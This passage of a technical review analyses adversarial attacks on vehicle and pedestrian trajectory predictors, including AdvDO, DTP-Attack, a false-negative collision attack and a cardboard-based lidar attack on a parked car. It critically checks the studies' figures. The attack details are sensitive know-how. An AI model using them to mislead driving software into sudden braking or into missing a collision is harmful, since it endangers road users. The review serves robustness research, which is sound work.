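Simple extrapolation would also be sensitive to such displacements. If an attacker moves the second-to-last position 0.2 m back and the last one 0.2 m forward, a car sampled at 2 Hz appears to travel 0.8 m/s too fast. A constant-velocity forecast from these two positions is shifted forward by 0.6 m after half a second and 2.6 m after three seconds, or 1.6 m on average. The models' mean ADE on ApolloScape was 1.88 m before the attack, and 86% of that is also about 1.6 m. The comparison is rough because a shift adds fully to the error only if it points in the same direction as the existing error. Still, it suggests that much of the added error at 0.2 m does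 not depend on a weakness specific to neural networks.

### What made the forecasts more or less vulnerable

The most accurate model was often not the most robust. Trajectron++ had the lowest ADE in metres on ApolloScape and NGSIM before the attack, but FQA had the lowest afterwards. Zhang and colleagues explain that FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changing earlier ones has little effect. Trajectron++ uses more features, but it calculates many of them from the same positions, so an attacker can alter all of those at once.

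*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives further evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. The three types of model it tested, all trained on recordings of real intersections, were similarly accurate on unaltered data but differed in their sensitivity to attacks.

Trajectron++ was more accurate with a map than without one on both original and attacked trajectories, but the attack added more to its ADE with a map (4.12 m) than without one (3.42 m). Zhang and colleagues state that the map lowered the ADE by 22% on original trajectories and by 31% on attacked ones, and conclude that a map makes a model less sensitive to changes in the past trajectory. However, the errors they list give reductions of 49% and 22%. The stated 22% and 31% match the reductions in ADE and FDE under attack.

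Attacks were weaker when they had to mislead more forecasts in a row. On ApolloScape, the automated vehicle makes a new forecast every half second, and an attack on a single forecast may lose its effect at the next one. To mislead six consecutive forecasts, an attacker has to craft 11 positions. Most of these positions appear in several forecasts, so a displacement that worsens one forecast can improve another.

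| Attack on ApolloScape | ADE increase | FDE increase | Sideways deviation | Deviation along the path | Deviations above 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 239% | 206% | 2.49 m | 6.31 m | 53.6% |
| All forecasts for 3 seconds | 142% | 127% | 0.95 m | 1.55 m | 22% |

The longer attack probably better indicates the danger on the road, because a planner continually receives new forecasts and can recover from a single bad one.

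Deleting half or all of the surrounding road users did not change the error under attack. In these cases, the forecast evidently depends mainly on the target's own path. This does not contradict the results of Roelofs and colleagues, who deleted neighbours without altering the target's past.

Scenes in which the target accelerated or braked at more than 1 m/s² on average were harder to predict. Without an attack, their ADE was 31% higher than that of other scenes, and with an attack it was 20% higher. Typical cases were turns at intersections and stops at stop lines, where the past trajectory often gives little sign of what the driver will do.

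### Transfer between models

An attacker who cannot run the actual predictor can craft a path against another model and hope that it also misleads the predictor. To measure how well this works on ApolloScape, Zhang and colleagues crafted paths against one model and tested them on another. They divided the second model's error by the first's and averaged this ratio over the six objectives.

| Model tested | Path crafted against FQA | Path crafted against GRIP++ | Path crafted against Trajectron++ |
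|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 100% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| GRIP++ | 42.8% | 100% | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | 100% |

About 90% of the transferred paths increased the new model's error, but often not by much. Even a path that has no effect has a ratio above zero, because every model makes some errors without an attack. Based on the ADE and FDE values, such a path would score about 8% when transferred from FQA to Trajectron++ and about 11% in the other direction. Compared with these baselines, the 64.7% for FQA is a strong transfer and the 16.5% for Trajectron++ is a weak one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that paths crafted against models with fewer input features cannot fully mislead a model that uses more.

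### The simulated hard-braking case

Zhang and colleagues tested whether wrong forecasts lead to dangerous decisions by combining an attack on GRIP++ with the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. A car drives next to the automated vehicle, and the attacker may move the car's positions by up to 0.5 m to make the forecasts deviate to the left for three seconds.

Before the attack, the forecasts were 0.18 m off to the side. The attack raised the average deviation to the left to 1.27 m, and for the first few time steps the predicted path crossed that of the automated vehicle. Under Apollo's rules, the vehicle would try to stop before the crossing point, which would take a deceleration of 12 m/s². That is more than the maximum configured for normal driving and more than most cars can achieve. The deviation was well below the 1.85 m threshold, so an error below the threshold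 can still matter if the other car is close enough.

In another scene, an attack made a car about 10 m ahead appear to brake. The average deviation towards the rear rose from 0.22 m to 2.99 m, and one predicted path was half as long as before. An attack can also hide a real manoeuvre. When a car moved into the automated vehicle's lane, the crafted path delayed the prediction of the lane change by 2.5 seconds.

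Zhang and colleagues also reproduced a false lane-change prediction with the complete Apollo 6.0 software in a simulator, and the automated vehicle braked. These cases show that an attack on the predictor can change how the vehicle drives, but a few selected scenes do not show how often this would happen.

### DTP-Attack

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets an error threshold and searches for the smallest change to the past trajectory that pushes the error above it, rather than searching for the largest error within a fixed limit on the change. The only feedback after each attempt is whether the error is above the threshold.

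The search begins with a random, often large, change that pushes the error above the threshold. It then takes a small random step sideways, which leaves the path about equally far from the original, followed by a step towards the original. If the error no longer exceeds the threshold, the search rejects the step and tries a smaller one. In one scene, the average change shrank from 9.48 m to 1.20 m after 24 attempts and to 0.29 m after 2,007.

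Li and colleagues tested GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on 100 scenes each from nuScenes and ApolloScape, with up to 1,000 attempts per scene. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if the forecast deviated by more than 2 m sideways or 3 m along the path and the crafted trajectory satisfied a model of vehicle motion.

| Model | Dataset | Original ADE | ADE under attack | Average change to the past | Success of directional attacks |
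|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 4.34 m | 8.27 m | 0.21 m | 81% |
| GRIP++ | ApolloScape | 1.66 m | 4.68 m | 0.29 m | 76% |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 3.84 m | 8.15 m | 0.12 m | 78% |
| Trajectron++ | ApolloScape | 1.00 m | 4.23 m | 0.36 m | 80% |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 1.99 m | 4.05 m | 0.45 m | 41% |

The attack raised ADE to 1.9 to 4.2 times its original value. Most of these errors are slightly above the thresholds Li and colleagues chose (7.5 m on nuScenes and 3.5 m on ApolloScape), as expected from a search that stops increasing the error once it exceeds the threshold. The multiples therefore depend partly on those thresholds and do not measure the worst possible case.

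The version with a map was the hardest to fool. Attacks succeeded about half as often as on the version without a map, and its ADE stayed well below the threshold despite larger changes to the past trajectories. This is better evidence than Zhang and colleagues' results that a map protects a predictor, although it comes from one model on one dataset.

The changes of 0.12 to 0.45 m are averages, so individual positions can move further. Li and colleagues label them as mean squared errors but give them in metres. If the values are squared, the typical displacement is their square root, 0.35 to 0.67 m. The search does not limit acceleration or turning, because Li and colleagues expect paths close to the original to be realistic anyway. They apply the vehicle model only when they count successes.

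They present the method as practical for a real attacker because it needs only to know whether the error exceeds the threshold. However, finding this out requires the forecast and the true future, neither of which the attacker can observe from another car. The attacker also needs a copy of the predictor to make a thousand attempts per scene, since no one can replay the same traffic situation that many times. The search therefore uses less information, but it is less clear that the attacker needs less access.

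Li and colleagues report that their method outperformed the particle swarm search for the same amount of change. They attribute this to the fixed physical limits, which they say trapped the swarm in poor solutions. However, they tested their new attack on old predictors, GRIP++ (2019) and Trajectron++ (2020).

### Attacks on newer predictors

*STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) tests four newer models, ADAPT, AutoBot, Wayformer and FJMP, which were published in 2022 and 2023. It uses rounD, a collection of drone recordings from German roundabouts. The attack comes from *Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, also by Schumann and colleagues. It alters the car's control inputs instead of its positions and also restricts its future path. The table gives the minADE of models trained on rounD. FJMP's code does not provide the gradients the attack needs, so *STEP* tests it only on paths crafted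 against other models.

| Model | No attack | Attack on ADAPT, up to 0.25 m | Attack on ADAPT, up to 1 m | Attack on the model itself, up to 0.25 m | Attack on the model itself, up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 m | 1.82 m | 2.32 m | 1.82 m | 2.32 m |
| AutoBot | 1.65 m | 14.48 m | 14.49 m | 14.48 m | 14.49 m |
| Wayformer | 1.36 m | 10.21 m | 10.31 m | 10.18 m | 10.23 m |
| FJMP | 2.02 m | 12.60 m | 12.52 m | not tested | not tested |

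ADAPT's error rose by 34% at the 1 m limit, while the errors of AutoBot and Wayformer were more than seven times as high even at 0.25 m. Without an attack, Wayformer was the most accurate of the four models. In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not need access to the exact model, because paths crafted against a similar one do as much harm.

Most of AutoBot's error may come from something that all the altered trajectories share, rather than from the search for the worst case. The error was about 14.5 m regardless of the size of the permitted change and of which model the researchers had attacked. If the search were responsible, a larger limit and a direct attack on AutoBot should have increased the error. The shared cause could be the smoothing that is part of the attack. Schumann and colleagues suggest that smoothing is also why some attacks slightly improved ADAPT's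 forecasts. Running the models on recorded trajectories that had been smoothed but not attacked would show whether smoothing causes the error.

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, used the same attack on Trajectron++ and ADAPT. Besides rounD, they used L-GAP, a set of left turns from a driving simulator. These are the ADE values without the defence:

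| Dataset | Model | No attack | Up to 0.25 m | Up to 0.5 m | Up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-GAP | Trajectron++ | 0.47 m | 0.66 m | 0.84 m | 2.06 m |
| L-GAP | ADAPT | 1.17 m | 1.87 m | 2.26 m | 2.95 m |
| rounD | Trajectron++ | 0.12 m | 4.99 m | 5.56 m | 6.34 m |
| rounD | ADAPT | 0.54 m | 0.66 m | 0.65 m | 0.75 m |

On rounD, the error of Trajectron++ jumped to 43 times its original value at the smallest limit, while ADAPT's hardly changed. On L-GAP, the errors of both models grew more gradually, and Trajectron++ remained more accurate at every limit. The roundabout data alone therefore do not justify calling ADAPT more robust in general. The sudden jump on rounD resembles the pattern in *STEP*, so the same explanation may apply.

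Researchers have also begun to attack predictors built on language models. In *EL-Attack*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to generate misleading past trajectories and tested it on VectorNet, TNT and their own Traj-LLM, which is based on a pre-trained language model. The attack succeeded in 89.2% of cases against VectorNet, 87.6% against TNT and 41.6% against Traj-LLM, whose ADE rose from 1.88 m to 3.11 m.

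Bai and colleagues take the lower rate to mean that the language model helps. But they trained the attack against VectorNet, so the rate may be lower only because the attack transfers less well to a very different model. An attack trained on Traj-LLM itself would be a fairer test. *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (Wang, 2025) also reports that predictors that use language models are vulnerable.

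Bai and colleagues also re-ran the search by Zhang and colleagues as a baseline. It succeeded in 49.6% of cases against VectorNet and 11.6% against TNT, and 62.4% of its paths for VectorNet and 14.8% for TNT violated the new study's physical limits. EL-Attack succeeded against TNT more than seven times as often as the older search. The strength of an attack therefore varies widely with the model and the definition of success, and a low success rate for one attack does not show that a predictor is safe from others. None of these studies tested attacks on Parallel ModeSeq or the other leading models of 2025 and 2026.

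### Misleading the predictor with a parked car

In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) doubt that an attacker could drive a calculated path precisely enough on a real road. They also point out that the path's effect on the predictor fades when normal positions make up much of the past trajectory. Their attack instead distorts the measured position of a parked car.

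The attacker places pieces of cardboard at calculated points around the car. The cardboard alters the lidar data, so the perception software misjudges the car's position and heading, and the tracker records movement that did not happen. The predictor may then forecast that the car will pull out, and the automated vehicle brakes. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, Lou and colleagues gave the first physical demonstration of such an attack. Their attack distorted only the most recent observation, while Yu and colleagues distort several in a row to make the effect last longer.

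Their method uses both kinds of search. It first uses projected gradient descent to find the false positions and headings that would bring the forecast closest to the automated vehicle's planned path. It then uses particle swarm optimisation to look for places to put the cardboard so that the perception software produces errors as close as possible to these.

Because the car really stays parked throughout, any movement that the model predicts is a real error.

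## Whether crafted trajectories could be driven, and what their errors mean

A crafted path that someone has to drive raises two problems that the parked car used by Yu and colleagues does not. First, a car may be unable to follow the path, in which case a bad forecast reveals little about real traffic. Second, even if a car could follow it, the recorded future may be impossible to reach from the altered position and speed, so a correct forecast may count as an error. In one experiment, the same predictor's error under attack was 4.0 m or 0.25 m, depending on the limits placed on the attack.

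### Limits taken from recorded data

Zhang and colleagues set their physical limits from each dataset's statistics to keep the crafted paths natural. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) object in *AdvDO* that such statistics are too coarse, since the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches only about 10 m/s².

However, 20 m/s² is the highest recorded value, not the limit Zhang and colleagues used. On nuScenes, they limited acceleration along the path to 2.6 m/s², which an ordinary car can reach. The objection applies more to ApolloScape, where the limit was 9.9 m/s².

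A second objection from Cao and colleagues is more convincing. They argue that an attack should limit a path's curvature $\kappa$, which is 1 divided by the turning radius, because curvature depends directly on the steering angle. Zhang and colleagues limited the sideways acceleration instead, which also depends on the speed $v$:

$$a_{\text{side}} = v^2 \kappa$$

A slow car's path can meet the nuScenes limit of 0.9 m/s² and still turn too tightly for the car to follow. At 1 m/s, the limit allows a turning radius of 1.1 m, but most cars need about 5 m. The minimum radius rises to 111 m at 10 m/s, which is a gentle bend. When Cao and colleagues ran the original search on nuScenes, 9% to 14% of the paths it produced exceeded their curvature limit.

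### Why the sampling rate matters

To estimate a car's acceleration from recorded positions, one compares each position $p_t$ with the ones before and after it:

$$a_t = \frac{p_{t+1} - 2p_t + p_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time between positions. If an attack moves $p_t$ by a distance $\delta$ and leaves its neighbours in place, the estimate changes by $2\delta/\Delta t^2$. For a shift of 0.1 m, this gives:

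| Sampling rate | Time between positions | Change in acceleration | Largest single shift that adds no more than 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 0.5 s | 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 m/s² | 25 cm |
| 10 Hz | 0.1 s | 0.2 / 0.01 = 20 m/s² | 1 cm |

The same 10 cm shift is therefore easy to drive in 2 Hz data and impossible in 10 Hz data. But 2 Hz data also leaves out much of the car's motion. At 10 m/s, a car travels 5 m between recorded positions, and the positions alone do not show whether it could have driven the path between them.

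A displacement that builds up gradually needs much less acceleration than a sudden one. A steady 1.5 m/s² for 1.1 seconds moves a car 0.9 m from where it would otherwise have been, which is nearly as far as Zhang and colleagues allow. A limit on distance alone therefore cannot separate possible paths from impossible ones.

Jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, is even harder to estimate. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that calculating jerk from positions 0.1 s apart amplifies measurement noise about a thousandfold. Even smooth motion, measured to the nearest centimetre, appears to have a jerk of around 20 m/s³. This exceeds every jerk limit Zhang and colleagues used, so testing unsmoothed 10 Hz data against such limits would mostly measure noise.

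### How AdvDO alters the controls

Cao and colleagues avoid moving positions directly. Their attack, AdvDO, changes the acceleration and steering that produce the positions, in five steps:

1. Take the recorded past, which on nuScenes consists of four positions half a second apart, and fill the gaps with straight lines to get a much denser path.
2. Use a model of vehicle motion to calculate the acceleration and curvature at each point of the dense path.
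3. Adjust these controls until the path is smooth enough for a real vehicle and still passes close to the recorded positions.
4. Change the controls slightly in the direction that increases the prediction error, using the predictor's gradients.
5. Convert the new controls back into positions, run the predictor again, and repeat from step 4, for 30 rounds in total.

The conversion uses a bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. In each time step, the acceleration $a$ changes the speed $v$, and the curvature $\kappa$ changes the heading $\theta$:

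$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t$$

The car then moves a distance $v_t\,\Delta t$ in the direction $\theta_t$. For example, at 10 m/s and a curvature of 0.01 per metre, it turns 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in one second. A car in this model cannot jump sideways, because every change of position comes from its speed and steering.

The search also has to keep the path plausible. In simplified form, it maximises

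$$E - \alpha\,C - \beta\,D - \gamma\,P$$

where $E$ is the prediction error, $C$ grows as the car gets closer to other road users, $D$ grows as it moves further from its original path, with a tolerance of 1 m, and $P$ grows as the speed, heading or controls approach or exceed physical limits. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each penalty.

Cao and colleagues test two versions. One fixes the car's state at the start of the observed past, so its current position and speed can change. The other fixes the current state and alters only how the car reached it.

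### AdvDO's results on two predictors

Cao and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, each with and without a map, on all 150 nuScenes validation scenes. For comparison, they ran Zhang and colleagues' search in its original form and in a corrected form with physical limits, including one on curvature. The table gives the ADE in metres.

| Model | No attack | Original search | Corrected search | AdvDO, current state fixed | AdvDO, starting state fixed |
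|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer, no map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++, no map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

The corrected search raised the ADE by at most 3%, while AdvDO raised it by 70% to 85% without breaking the curvature limit in any scene. The corrected search was evidently weak, probably because it shrinks every displacement whenever one of them breaks a limit. Its small effect therefore doesn't show that the two predictors are robust to attacks that respect physical limits.

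The version with a fixed current state raised the ADE by only 15% to 32%. Most of the increase in error therefore depended on changing the car's latest position, speed or heading. *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (2024) also reports that almost all of the same two models' sensitivity to input changes is to the most recent position and velocity.

Simple extrapolation would also be vulnerable to AdvDO, as with the attack by Zhang and colleagues. An extra acceleration of 0.33 m/s² over the observed 1.5 seconds moves the car about 0.4 m forward and makes it 0.5 m/s faster. A constant-velocity forecast would then be about 2 m further ahead on average over the next six seconds. AdvDO's strongest version raised the ADE by less than that, 1.3 to 1.6 m.

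### The simulated planners

Cao and colleagues tested whether the wrong forecasts affect driving by passing them to two simulated planners. One is rule-based and keeps the automated vehicle in the middle of its lane. The other can leave the lane centre to avoid an obstacle. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly calculates the best short-term path and speed. The table gives the number of scenes, out of 150, in which the vehicle collided or left the road.

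| Outcome under attack | One plan for 6 seconds | New plan every 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, rule-based planner | 26 | 12 |
| Collisions, MPC planner | 10 | 7 |
| Left the road, MPC planner | 43 | 23 |

Replanning prevented about half of the failures overall, which suggests that errors from a single forecast overstate the danger.

The numbers do not show how many failures the attack caused, because Cao and colleagues do not list the same planners' results without an attack. The simulation also replays the recorded paths of all the other cars, so those cars cannot brake in response to the automated vehicle. In one example, the automated vehicle stops because of a wrong forecast and a car hits it from behind, though a real driver might have braked.

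Cao and colleagues also checked whether the crafted paths look like normal driving. They showed five licensed drivers 50 of these paths on a map, and the drivers judged an average of 2.2 (4.4%) to break traffic rules. This is reassuring, but a path can obey every traffic rule and still look odd. The drivers also apparently did not rate any recorded paths for comparison.

A second check estimates how much the altered path would affect the plans of nearby road users. This influence changed by 1.12 when AdvDO kept the current state fixed, by 1.34 when it kept the starting state fixed, and by 2.33 with the original search. AdvDO therefore altered the car's role in the scene less than the original search did, although it harmed the forecasts more when the current state was free to change.

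### Whether the car could still reach the recorded future

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) agree with altering controls instead of positions but argue that this is not enough, because even a path that a car could drive may leave it unable to continue as the recorded car did.

Suppose a car enters a left turn of 8 m radius at 5 m/s. It needs a sideways acceleration of 5²/8 = 3.1 m/s², which is brisk but possible. If the altered past has it arriving at 9 m/s, the same turn needs 9²/8 = 10.1 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. A predictor that forecasts the car going straight on is probably right, yet its forecast will be many metres from the recorded turn. In 10 Hz data, moving only the last position forward by 0.4 m adds the extra 4 m/s.

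AdvDO's version with a fixed current state avoids this problem. The car ends its altered past at its recorded position, speed and heading, so it can drive the recorded future as easily as before. Cao and colleagues used this version to study a strictly limited attack and did not present it as a way to keep the recorded future reachable. They also note that the attack cannot mislead several forecasts in a row, since each new forecast has a new current state.

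### Altering the future as well as the past

Schumann and colleagues let the attack change the future path too, but require it to stay close to the recorded one. If the search finds such a path, a car could have driven the altered past path and then carried out much the same manoeuvre.

Like AdvDO, their attack changes acceleration and curvature, then uses a vehicle model to convert them into positions. It can change acceleration by at most 2 m/s² at any step, and the resulting acceleration must stay within the dataset's range. It can change curvature by at most 0.05 per metre, and the resulting curvature may never exceed 0.2 per metre, which corresponds to a turning radius of 5 m.

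A separate penalty keeps the car within 0.9 m of its recorded path, so that it stays in its lane. For a position at distance $d$, the penalty is

$$-\ln(0.9 - d)$$

It is 0.1 when $d$ is 0 and 4.6 when $d$ is 0.89 m, and grows without limit as $d$ approaches 0.9 m. For the past, $d$ is the distance between the altered and recorded positions at the same moment. For the future, it is the shortest distance to any part of the recorded path, so the car may be early or late as long as it follows roughly the same line.

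They tested the attack on Trajectron++ with recordings from L-GAP, a driving-simulator study in which drivers had to turn left across the path of an oncoming automated vehicle. According to Schumann and colleagues, the test set contains 1,024 left turns by 16 people. The model received 12 past positions at 10 Hz and forecast the next 1.2 seconds. It made each forecast at the last moment the automated vehicle could still stop before the intersection, because a wrong forecast would be most dangerous then.

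### Errors and the accelerations behind them

The table shows the results of attacks designed to maximise the ADE. Trajectron++ produced 100 forecasts per scene, and the ADE is the average over all of them. Acceleration is the average magnitude over the past trajectory, and displacement is the largest shift in any past position, averaged over scenes.

| What the attack may change | ADE | Average acceleration | Largest displacement |
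|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² | none |
| Past positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² | 0.77 m |
| Past positions, within the limits of Zhang and colleagues | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² | 0.71 m |
| Past controls | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.84 m |
| Past and future controls | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.15 m |

No car can accelerate at 53 or 49 m/s², which is about five times the acceleration of gravity. The errors of 3 to 4 m therefore show how the model responds to paths that nobody could drive. Schumann and colleagues conclude that much of the accuracy loss usually reported for such attacks probably comes from physically impossible input, and that simple filters could detect such input.

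The three attacks that change only the past trajectory displace it by similar amounts, but the prediction errors they cause differ by a factor of up to four. The difference comes from how the displacement changes over time. Position-based attacks concentrate their changes in the last few positions, while control-based attacks build them up gradually.

If an attack moves only the last position by 0.77 m, the car appears to travel 7.7 m/s faster or slower than it did. A constant-velocity forecast from the last two positions would be off by 5.8 m on average over the next 1.2 seconds. Trajectron++ had a lower average displacement error (ADE) of 4.0 m. The large errors are therefore roughly what one would expect from any predictor that treats the latest positions as accurate.

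Limiting the future makes no such difference if the attack moves positions directly. In Hagenus's master's thesis, which covers the same experiments as Schumann and colleagues, this combination gave an ADE of 4.074 m with an average acceleration of 54 m/s². In the example the thesis illustrates, the search left the recorded future unchanged and joined it to the altered past with a jump, which was possible because only a vehicle model forces the two to fit together.

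### How much of the remaining error is a real mistake

Under the most realistic limits, the attack still more than doubled the ADE, from 0.115 m to 0.250 m, which Schumann and colleagues regard as a substantial loss of accuracy. But their formula compares the forecast with the recorded future, even when the attack has moved the car and changed its future. If an attack moves the car forward by 0.15 m and the model correctly continues from there, the whole forecast is 0.15 m ahead of the recorded positions, and the formula counts that as an error.

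The rise in ADE was 0.135 m, slightly less than the average displacement of 0.15 m. Without limits on the future, the rise was 0.915 m and the displacement 0.84 m. In both cases the error grew by about as much as the car had been shifted. The comparison is rough because these are averages, and a shift adds fully to an error only if both point in the same direction. But most of the added error could come from the shift itself rather than from mistakes in the forecasts. Comparing the forecasts with the altered future as well would help separate the two.

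When the search maximised the error at the last time step instead of the average, it raised the ADE to 0.581 m under the same limits, compared with the earlier 0.250 m. The search for the largest ADE had therefore missed a more harmful path. One reason may be that the distance penalty grows from the first centimetre, so it penalises even changes well within the limit.

Schumann and colleagues later applied the attack to both Trajectron++ and ADAPT on L-GAP, in their work on randomized smoothing, a defence that averages forecasts over noisy copies of the input. Displacements of up to 0.25 m raised the ADE by 0.19 m for Trajectron++ and by 0.70 m for ADAPT. A shift of the starting position could explain the increase for Trajectron++ but not for ADAPT, where it was almost three times the permitted displacement. For at least some models, then, realistic attacks can do more than move the forecast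 along with the car.

### Hiding a coming collision

Most attacks try to make the predictor forecast something that does not happen. Schumann and colleagues also propose the opposite, which they call a false negative collision attack. The attacker drives into the automated vehicle's path, but the predictor keeps forecasting a safe future until it is too late.

The search changes the future path to bring the car as close as possible to the automated vehicle, and changes the past so that the model's new forecasts stay close to those it made from the recorded past. The usual limit on distance from the recorded future does not apply, because the collision requires a different future.

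With control changes, 72% of the altered futures ended in a collision. The past positions moved by no more than 7 cm on average, and the forecasts stayed about as close to the recorded, harmless future (0.123 m, compared with 0.115 m before the changes). The model's mistake came only 1.2 seconds before the possible collision, which leaves the automated vehicle almost no time to react.

Attacks on positions reached similar collision rates of 71% to 74%, but those rates mean less. In the thesis's example, the search with free positions moved one future point onto the automated vehicle and left the rest of the path unchanged, a collision no car could cause.

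It is also unclear how much the altered past contributes. A driver who has behaved normally can still pull out at the last moment, and no predictor can rule this out from past positions. Under the attack's limits, a stationary car can move about 1.5 m forward in 1.2 seconds, which may be enough to block the lane. Running the attack with only the future altered would show whether the small changes to the past make any difference. If the collisions remain just as hard to predict, the result shows a limit of any forecast rather than a weakness of Trajectron++.

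An attack with the more common goal of making the model predict a collision had very little effect. When both past and future were limited, the share of forecasts that ended in a collision rose from 1.5% to 2.0%.

### Limits of the simulator study

The main experiment covers one predictor and one manoeuvre, and the recordings may contain far fewer left turns than Schumann and colleagues state. According to the thesis, selecting critical moments yielded only 53 samples of cars turning left and 973 of cars standing still. That total of 1,026 is almost the same as the 1,024 in the later paper, and the main results are identical.

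If most of the cars were stationary, that would help to explain the very low ADE without an attack, since a stationary car is easy to predict. It would also explain why the impossible paths had an average turning radius of less than 5 cm, because a car that jitters on the spot appears to change direction at almost no speed.

It may also exaggerate the effect of limiting the future. A moving car that has gained half a metre can continue along its recorded path slightly early, which the limits allow. The recorded path of a car that never moves is a single point. If the attack pushes that car forward, it has to stop within 0.9 m of that point, so it cannot move far or fast. So the fall in ADE from 1.030 m to 0.250 m could be smaller for cars that are really turning. Separate results for the 53 turning cars would settle this, although the sample is small.

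The comparison with Zhang and colleagues has another weakness because L-GAP includes crashes with extreme accelerations and turns. These loosen the limits taken from the data so much that the limits exclude very little. Schumann and colleagues say that this limits their conclusions. Cao and colleagues found far milder problems with the same method on nuScenes, where about one path in ten had a curvature violation. Part of the difference probably comes from the sampling rate, since the same shift implies 25 times as much acceleration at 10 Hz as at 2 Hz.

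Schumann and colleagues later tested the method on another manoeuvre, in which the attacking car tries to enter a roundabout ahead of the automated vehicle. With displacements of up to 0.25 m, the error rose by 22% for ADAPT but to 43 times its original value for Trajectron++. These results differ too much to support a general estimate of how much harm a realistic attack can do.

### Other ways to keep attacks realistic

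DTP-Attack relies on closeness to the original path, instead of physical limits, to keep its trajectories realistic. This is reasonable at the low sampling rate of its datasets but would fail on data such as Waymo's, which is sampled at 10 Hz. The average change for GRIP++ on nuScenes was 0.21 m. Moving one position by that much adds 1.7 m/s² of acceleration at 2 Hz and 42 m/s² at 10 Hz.

*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) also criticises earlier attacks for neglecting realistic scenarios and concealment. Its method first finds harmful positions, then fits a smooth path through them with a path-following algorithm that steers towards a point a fixed distance ahead. According to the thesis, the method also tries to connect the altered past to the recorded future. If so, reachability had received some attention before 2025, although forcing the path back to the exact recorded positions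 may itself produce unnatural driving.

In their review of earlier work, Schumann and colleagues describe two other approaches. Dong and colleagues (2025) penalise sharp curves and sudden changes in curvature. Fan and colleagues (2024) use a neural network trained to distinguish altered paths from recorded ones, then look for vehicle controls that reproduce the result as closely as possible. Unlike physical limits, such a network can reject paths that are drivable but unusual. However, it assesses a path only by its resemblance to the training recordings, so it may also reject rare manoeuvres that real drivers perform.

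*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* also applies physical limits after the search, recalculating its measure of how varied the generated collisions are under stricter limits on vehicle motion. Applied to attacks on predictors, the same check would show how quickly the average error falls as the permitted acceleration and curvature become more realistic.

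## How pedestrian predictors respond

A pedestrian can stop within a step, turn on the spot or move sideways, so the limits on steering and acceleration that keep a car's crafted path realistic barely restrict a person's. The main vehicle studies also give no separate results for pedestrians as targets. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues included pedestrians in their test data but did not report them separately, and Roelofs and colleagues scored only the automated vehicle's own path. The evidence on pedestrians comes from other studies, which mostly use recordings of people on pavements and campuses.

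### What differs for pedestrians

The ETH and UCY recordings contain a position every 0.4 seconds, so moving one past position by 0.2 m adds 2 × 0.2 / 0.4² = 2.5 m/s² of apparent acceleration. A person can accelerate that much in any direction, but a car cannot move straight sideways. Hagenus and colleagues define natural robustness by the physical limits of vehicles, so their definition would need different limits for pedestrians.

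After a change to the past trajectory, a pedestrian can also still follow the recorded future more often than a car can. A person who arrives 0.2 m too far to the left can return to the recorded path within a step, whereas a car that enters a turn too fast may be unable to complete it. But this agility also makes pedestrians harder to predict, because their past motion rules out fewer futures.

Many pedestrian predictors receive only positions. Zamboni, Kefato and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with Convolutional Neural Networks*, assume that nothing is known about the surroundings, so a missing-map test does not apply to their models. They subtract the last observed position from all the others but do not rotate the scene by a heading, so a wrong heading cannot harm their predictions as it did those of the vehicle models. Their LSTM had an average ADE of 0.535 m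 with the subtraction and 3.302 m with raw coordinates, whose origin differs between scenes.

Pedestrians also cover much less ground. If an error moves only the last observed position forward by 0.2 m, the road user appears to move 0.5 m/s too fast at 2.5 Hz.

| | Pedestrian at 1.4 m/s | Car at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Error in apparent speed | 36% | 5% |
| True distance covered in 4.8 seconds | 6.7 m | 48 m |
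| Error of a constant-velocity forecast after 4.8 seconds | 2.6 m | 2.6 m |
| Error as a share of the distance | 39% | 5% |

A predicted position that is off by 2.6 m along a car's path is still in the car's lane, but an error of the same size can put a pedestrian in the road instead of on the pavement.

### A search for predicted collisions

In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (2021), Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues altered one pedestrian's past positions to make a model predict a collision with a neighbour. People rarely walk into each other, so they treat a predicted collision as a sign that the model has not learned how people behave around others. They let the attack move each past position by up to 0.2 m because methods for locating people have an average error above that.

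After each change, the model forecasts everyone's path again. For every neighbour $j$ and future step $t$, the attack calculates the distance

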